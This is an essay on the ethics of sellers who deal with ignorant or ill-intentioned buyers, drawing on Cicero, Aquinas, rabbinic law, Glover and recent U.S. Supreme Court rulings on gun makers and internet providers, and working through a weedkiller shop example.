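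A killer and his client want their deal as much as a drug user wants to buy drugs. But the victim has not waived any claim, and he and his family have every reason to go to the police. When everyone directly involved in a deal is willing, it may go unreported. That makes a ban hard to enforce, and the trade can continue where no one checks the product or protects the people taking part. This does not show that drug bans have failed, because more people might take drugs if they were legal.

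Roth would decide such questions by asking whether a ban reduces the behavior, what else it causes, and whether regulation would work better. Brennan and Jaworski give an example where regulation might work better. Suppose people only ever give a certain harmful drug as a gift, and it is so badly made that the impurities cause further illness. A legal market could make things better, because companies that feared lawsuits would sell a purer product. Taking or supplying the drug would still be wrong, but perhaps the law should allow its sale.

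Roth writes, "We can't resolve these challenges using moral argumentation." He is right that we can't use moral argument to predict how many people will break a law, but we also need to decide which results matter. In 1998, 60 percent of California's voters supported a ban on selling horsemeat. As Roth observes, the ban would have been unnecessary if nobody had wanted to buy it. Researchers might be able to find out how much horsemeat Californians would eat if it were legal, and how much they buy illegally now. Voters would still have to decide whether eating a horse is any worse than eating a cow.

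## Deciding what a seller may do when buyers are bad or ignorant

When the gardener with a mossy lawn buys weedkiller that does nothing to moss, she and the shopkeeper end up $15 worse off between them, whatever he knew. But he cheated her only if he told her that it killed moss while knowing that it didn't, and he did nothing wrong if he believed that it did. To judge him, we have to ask what he knew, said and intended.

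### The merchant at Rhodes

In *On Duties*, the Roman statesman Cicero imagines a famine on Rhodes. An honest merchant arrives from Alexandria with grain, which he can sell at a very high price. On the way he saw several other grain ships bound for Rhodes, and nobody on the island knows about them. Cicero asks whether the merchant may sell his grain without mentioning the other ships.

Cicero gives the arguments to two Stoic philosophers, Diogenes of Babylon and his pupil Antipater. Diogenes held that a seller must declare any defects the law requires him to and must not misrepresent his goods, but may otherwise get the best price he can. Diogenes' merchant has brought grain and charges no more than his competitors, so he asks whom he has wronged. Antipater held that the seller must tell the buyer everything he knows. He argued that people are born to serve one another, and that this merchant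 is keeping hungry people from learning that relief is close.

Diogenes replies that failing to reveal something is different from concealing it. He points out that the merchant doesn't tell his customers about the nature of the gods, though they would gain more from that than from knowing the price of wheat. He adds that if human fellowship obliged the merchant to put his customers' interests first, he would have to give the grain away. A modern defender could add that a merchant who had to announce the ships behind him would have less reason to hurry, which is similar to Zwolinski's argument about high prices after disasters.

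Cicero decided that the merchant should tell the buyers what he knew. He agreed that merely keeping quiet is not concealment, which he defined as trying, for your own profit, to keep people from finding out something they have an interest in knowing. This answers the point about the gods, because the merchant does not profit from keeping quiet about them.

Suppose wheat costs 10 drachmas a measure today and will cost 4 tomorrow. A household that buys 30 measures, enough for a month, pays 300. If it knew about the ships, it could buy one measure today and the other 29 tomorrow, for 126. The merchant's silence costs the household 174 drachmas. The money goes to him, so this is only a price effect, but the money comes from people who are short of food.

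### Hidden defects

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas discussed the same merchant in *Question 77. Cheating, which is committed in buying and selling*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*. He thought that mentioning the ships or lowering the price would be "exceedingly virtuous", but that justice required neither. He reasoned that a defect makes goods worth less now than they seem to be, while the wheat is worth its current price and will be worth less only when the other merchants arrive.

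Aquinas was much stricter about defects. He held that we need not always help other people but must never expose them to danger or loss, as a seller does when he hands over defective goods. If the defect is hidden, as when someone sells a tottering house as a safe one, the seller must reveal it or compensate the buyer. If it is obvious, as when a horse has only one eye, he need not point it out as long as he has reduced the price enough, because the buyer might then demand too large a discount.

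Diogenes had mocked the idea that an auctioneer should shout that he has an unsanitary house for sale. Aquinas agreed that a public announcement would be a mistake, because it would scare off people who might still find the thing useful. But he thought the seller should tell each person who makes an offer about the defect.

Aquinas's distinction works well for someone who buys a loaf's worth of wheat to eat tonight. It works less well for a household stocking up for a month, which pays 10 drachmas for wheat that will be worth 4 when it gets eaten. Cicero reports a Roman case that makes the distinction look even less clear. The augurs, priests who watched the sky for omens, ordered Claudius Centumalus to pull down the parts of his house that blocked their view. He sold the house without mentioning the order. The augurs then gave the buyer the same order, and he obeyed it before learning that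 Claudius had received it first. There was nothing wrong with the building, and the loss was still in the future when Claudius sold it, but Marcus Cato ruled that he had to pay because he had known about the order and kept quiet. The augurs had already given that order before the sale, just as the grain ships were already on their way when the wheat was sold.

Still, Aquinas's rule is easier to follow, because we can expect a shopkeeper to know what his weedkiller does, but we can hardly expect him to report everything he has heard about next month's prices.

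### Lying, silence and other people's mistakes

Cicero also tells the story of Canius, who wanted a country house near Syracuse. A banker named Pythius invited him to dinner at his villa and arranged for the local fishermen to fish in front of it. They laid their catch at Pythius's feet, and he told Canius that all the fish in Syracuse were there. Canius insisted on buying the villa at whatever price Pythius asked. The next day there were no boats, and a neighbor told Canius that nobody ever fished there. The boats would have deceived Canius even if Pythius had said nothing. The jurist Aquilius defined this kind of fraud as "pretending one thing and practising another".

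The table shows where the three writers disagree.

| What the seller does | Diogenes | Cicero | Aquinas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresents the goods | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Keeps quiet about a hidden defect | Permissible unless the law requires him to tell | Wrong | Wrong |
| Keeps quiet about the other ships | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible, though telling is better |

(Diogenes weakens his position by adding that nobody calls it swindling to advertise a badly built villa as a fine one.)

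A lie is the easiest of these to condemn because it invalidates the buyer's consent. Silence about a hidden defect is nearly as bad. Diogenes says buyers can use their own judgment, but Aquinas points out that they can't judge a defect they can't see.

A seller who profits from a mistake he did nothing to cause is harder to judge. Suppose the label is accurate, but the gardener has read in a magazine that the product kills moss, and she tells the shopkeeper so at the till. He could correct her in one sentence. If he takes her $80 instead, he makes $20 and she loses $35. A book dealer who spots a rare first edition at a flea market also profits from someone else's ignorance, but he spent years learning to recognize it, and without people like him the book might have ended up in the trash. That partly excuses him for paying the marked price. Aquinas would not have accepted this excuse, since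 he thought a buyer who knowingly pays the price of copper for gold must make up the difference. He also cites Augustine's example of a man who paid the just price for a book when the seller, out of ignorance, had asked for less.

We might ask sellers to follow a rule they would accept if they didn't know whether they would be buying or selling. In *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, Rivero Wildemauwe (2023) models people who give some weight to their own profit and some to how they would fare if their trading partner behaved as they do. When every sale creates a surplus, any weight on this second, moral consideration, however small, makes trade efficient. But when some sellers know that their product is worth less to the buyer than it cost, only a high weight does.

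The sale to the gardener is of the second kind. If the shopkeeper had an equal chance of being in her position, his $20 gain and her $35 loss would average out to a loss of $7.50. In a simplified version of the model, he would refuse to sell only if he gave that thought more than about 57 percent of the weight. If the bottle were worth $70 to her, he would sell however moral he was, because the sale would create a surplus of $10, but she would lose $10 because he kept quiet. Someone who cares about honesty has to care about how he gets the money as well as the size of the surplus.

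### Stumbling blocks

The book of Leviticus forbids placing a stumbling block before the blind. Rabbis interpreted "the blind" to include people who lack information. An early commentary gives the example of someone who advises a man to sell his field and buy a donkey, while secretly planning to get the field himself.

The rabbis also applied the verse to people who know that something is forbidden but want it anyway. In the Talmud's example, nobody may hand a cup of wine to a nazirite, someone who has vowed not to drink wine. In the twelfth century, Maimonides explained that such people's desires blind them to the right path.

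It helps to treat misleading the ignorant and supplying the wrongdoer as the same offense, because in both cases the seller can see that the buyer is about to stumble and helps it happen. But the remedies differ. Telling the gardener with the moss one fact is enough, but that won't work on the woman who wants to kill her neighbor's fruit trees, because she already knows all the facts. The victims differ too, since the nazirite himself stumbles in the rabbis' example, while in the orchard case the neighbor has a stronger complaint against the shopkeeper than the buyer does.

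### Idols, swords and plows

Aquinas discusses bad buyers when he asks whether it is a sin to make finery for women. In New Advent's *Question 169. Modesty in the outward apparel*, he argues that people sin by making things that nobody can use without sin, such as idols. People who make swords or arrows do not sin, because people can use these well or badly. He thinks that making goods most people misuse is not wrong in itself, but he follows Plato in holding that rulers should get rid of them.

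The Mishnah, a code of Jewish law from about 200 CE, contains a similar distinction. Every seventh year, farmers had to leave their land fallow. During that year a craftsman could not sell a plow, whose only use was forbidden, but he could sell a sickle or a cart. The school of Hillel even let people sell a plowing cow, because the buyer might want to eat it.

These divisions help someone decide whether to make or stock a product at all. They help less with a particular customer, such as Brennan and Jaworski's man who wants a baseball bat so that he can kill his girlfriend, because bats also have good uses.

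### What makes a seller complicit

To judge that sale, we need to know how far the seller shares responsibility for what the buyer does, which depends partly on how specific the seller's knowledge is. Suppose one customer in 1,000 misuses weedkiller. A shop that sells to ten customers has about a 1 percent chance of serving someone who misuses it, a shop that sells to 1,000 has a 63 percent chance, and a shop that sells to 10,000 can be practically certain. If being certain that someone will misuse a product were enough to make a seller complicit, the largest shop would be complicit and the smallest would not, though they treat every customer the same way. A shopkeeper who knows that this woman means to poison those trees bears more responsibility, because he can refuse to sell to her without turning anyone else away.

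The seller's intentions count too. A shopkeeper who hopes the trees will die, and tells the buyer how much to pour on each root, is her partner. One who only wants his $20 would be just as happy if she changed her mind. He is less bad, but he still knowingly helps to destroy an orchard, and we can blame him for caring so little about it.

Another question is how much the seller contributes to the harm. If he sells her a sandwich, he gives her energy for the job, but she could have got that from any food, whereas the weedkiller directly kills the trees. As with the polluted stream, philosophers disagree about whether he could contribute to the harm without making a difference to it.

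The worse the harm, the smaller the risk a seller should accept. A 1 percent chance that a customer will poison his family is a strong reason to refuse him arsenic, even though the same chance that he will overwater his roses is no reason to refuse him a hose.

### "If I don't sell it, someone else will"

Suppose another shop across the road sells the same bottle. If the shopkeeper refuses to serve her, she will buy it there. The trees will die anyway, and the only effect of his refusal will be that his competitor gets the $20.

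The philosopher Jonathan Glover observed in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) that most of us are reluctant to take this kind of argument seriously, but that it is very hard to fault if we judge decisions entirely by their consequences. He distinguished it from other arguments that one person's act matters little, such as the claim that one person's share of a harm is too small to notice.

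The simplest reply is that the woman may not get the bottle elsewhere. The other shop might be closed, its owner might also refuse, or she might calm down while crossing the road. Even if she has a 90 percent chance of getting it, refusing has a 10 percent chance of preventing a $150 loss (the $60 bottle and the $90 orchard, counting nothing for her malice), which is worth $15. The shopkeeper's lost profit doesn't reduce this figure, because the $20 either goes to his competitor or stays in her purse.

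Sometimes the claim is true only because other sellers rely on it too. If each of two shopkeepers sells because the other would, both are right about what the other will do, but the trees die when the shopkeepers could have saved them by both refusing to sell.

Another reply is that accepting the argument would have bad effects. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), lecture notes on Glover's essay, people would use bad versions of it to rationalize terrible behavior. A consequentialist might respond that only a few people who can apply it carefully should know about it. But then a company could hardly offer it in public as a defense of its sales.

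People who object that it is unfair to profit from a wrong may not be thinking about consequences. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) makes this point about a similar dispute. Someone who worries about fairness thinks acting unfairly is bad whether or not it burdens anyone else. Similarly, a hired killer is still a murderer even if a rival would have taken the job.

The rabbis gave the defense some weight. They applied the biblical verse to giving a nazirite wine only if he could not have reached it himself, as when a river lay between them. Many later authorities held that helping him when he could have reached it alone was still wrong, but less seriously. That seems a reasonable way to treat a seller who really is replaceable, since he does not add to the neighbor's loss but has still chosen to be the one who helps.

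The defense is much better when the replacement would do more harm. If a pharmacist stopped giving drug users clean needles and they got dirty ones from someone else, her refusal would make things worse. But her defense is then that she does some good, which is a stronger claim than that she makes no difference.

### Smith & Wesson v. Mexico

American courts have had to decide when a company is an accomplice to its customers' crimes. Mexico has one gun store and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, but its government says up to 90 percent of the guns recovered at crime scenes there came from the United States. In 2021 Mexico sued seven American manufacturers, including Smith & Wesson, Colt and Glock. A federal law bars most lawsuits against gun companies over crimes other people commit with their products. Mexico relied on an exception for companies that knowingly violate gun laws, and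 argued that the manufacturers had done so by aiding and abetting dealers' illegal sales.

Mexico alleged that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. It also alleged that they failed to impose controls on their dealers, such as a ban on bulk sales, and designed guns to attract drug cartels. One Colt pistol bore a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata and a line about dying on your feet.

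The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico in June 2025. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Justice Elena Kagan (2025) wrote that an accomplice must take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about" and act to make it succeed. An ordinary merchant is not liable for every misuse of his goods, even if he knows that some customers will misuse them.

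Justice Kagan compared two earlier cases. In 1943 the Court upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Direct Sales sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, although officials had warned the company that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. By contrast, in 2023 the Court dismissed a suit against Twitter and other companies whose platforms the terrorist group ISIS had used. They had treated ISIS like their other users and failed to remove it.

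The Court thought the gun manufacturers were more like Twitter. Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that they assisted, or named the dealers responsible. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, not directly to dealers, and Mexico gave no good reason to think they knew which dealers were breaking the law. By Mexico's own account, they sold to everyone on the same terms. Failing to supervise dealers was an omission, and omissions rarely make anyone an accomplice. Many law-abiding people also bought the guns that cartels liked.

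None of this shows that the manufacturers behaved well. Justice Kagan accepted that they knew some dealers routinely broke the law and that they could have done more to identify those dealers and cut them off. She called this "a lesser wrong" and said that responsible manufacturers might well restrict how dealers sell their guns. The Court decided only that the manufacturers' conduct wasn't aiding and abetting. Aquinas thought that human law should forbid only the wrongs that would make it impossible for people to live together, so he would not have expected it to cover every bad seller.

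In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court applied a similar approach to copyright in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Over about two years, Cox, an internet provider, had received 163,148 notices linking its subscribers' connections to illegal copying. According to Sony, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for copying during that time and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion, but the Court reversed the judgment, holding that a provider is liable only if it intends people to use its service for copying. To prove intent, Sony had to show that Cox encouraged the copying or that its service had no substantial lawful use. This test is close to Aquinas's distinction between idols and swords.

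Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seems to have rejected a test that appeals courts had used for over 50 years, under which anyone who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it was liable. Two justices agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability" (Axios, *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case*, 2026). The older test is closer than the majority's to how most of us would judge a shopkeeper.

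### Three shopkeepers

If the woman tells the shopkeeper that she wants the bottle of weedkiller to use on her neighbor's fruit trees, he should refuse to sell it. He knows what she plans, she needs the weedkiller to do it, and refusing costs him only $20. If he sold it to her as he would to anyone else, a court that followed Justice Kagan's reasoning might not call him an accomplice, but the neighbor could still justly blame him. If he realizes what she meant only after she has left, he should warn the neighbor.

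More often the seller would only suspect the buyer. She might ask how much weedkiller it takes to kill an apple tree, but she may want to remove one of her own. An innocent sale creates a surplus of $40 and a malicious one loses $150, so on average the sale does harm if the chance of malice is above 40/190, or about 21 percent. He can ask her whose tree it is before he resorts to guessing. Shopkeepers who refuse people because they look suspicious will insult many innocent customers, probably from some groups more than others.

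Suppose a shopkeeper knows only that 1 customer in 1,000 will poison someone's trees. If he sells 1,000 bottles, the 999 ordinary sales produce $39,960 of surplus and the other one loses $150, so he may keep selling. He need not question every customer if that would cost $1 a bottle, because he would spend $1,000 to prevent a loss of $150. But suppose instead that 1 customer in 1,000 used the product to kill a person. If we value a life at $10 million, each bottle would do $10,000 of expected harm, and he should stop selling it unless he could keep it from the killers, even though 999 in 1,000 customers would still be innocent gardeners.

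A shopkeeper who knows that the label misleads is in a different position, even if every customer means well. Suppose the manufacturer has printed a picture of dying moss on the bottle, and one buyer in ten wants it for moss. That buyer pays $80 for something worth $45 to her because of a picture that the shopkeeper knows is false. The sale to her loses $15, while the other nine buyers and the shop gain $360 between them. The total surplus is still $345, so someone who looked only at that might see little reason to complain.

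The seller can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't print the label, because he put the bottle on his shelf for customers to read, much as Pythius put boats in front of his villa. He doesn't have to stop selling it, since that would deprive the other nine of a product that works for them. A sign on the shelf saying that it doesn't kill moss would be enough.

If he learns the truth only after selling some bottles, he has not cheated anyone, but Aquinas would still have him compensate the buyers who wanted it for moss. Paying the gardener $35 would leave her no worse off than if she had kept her money. He made $20 on her bottle, so he would lose $15 overall, and he could fairly bill the manufacturer.
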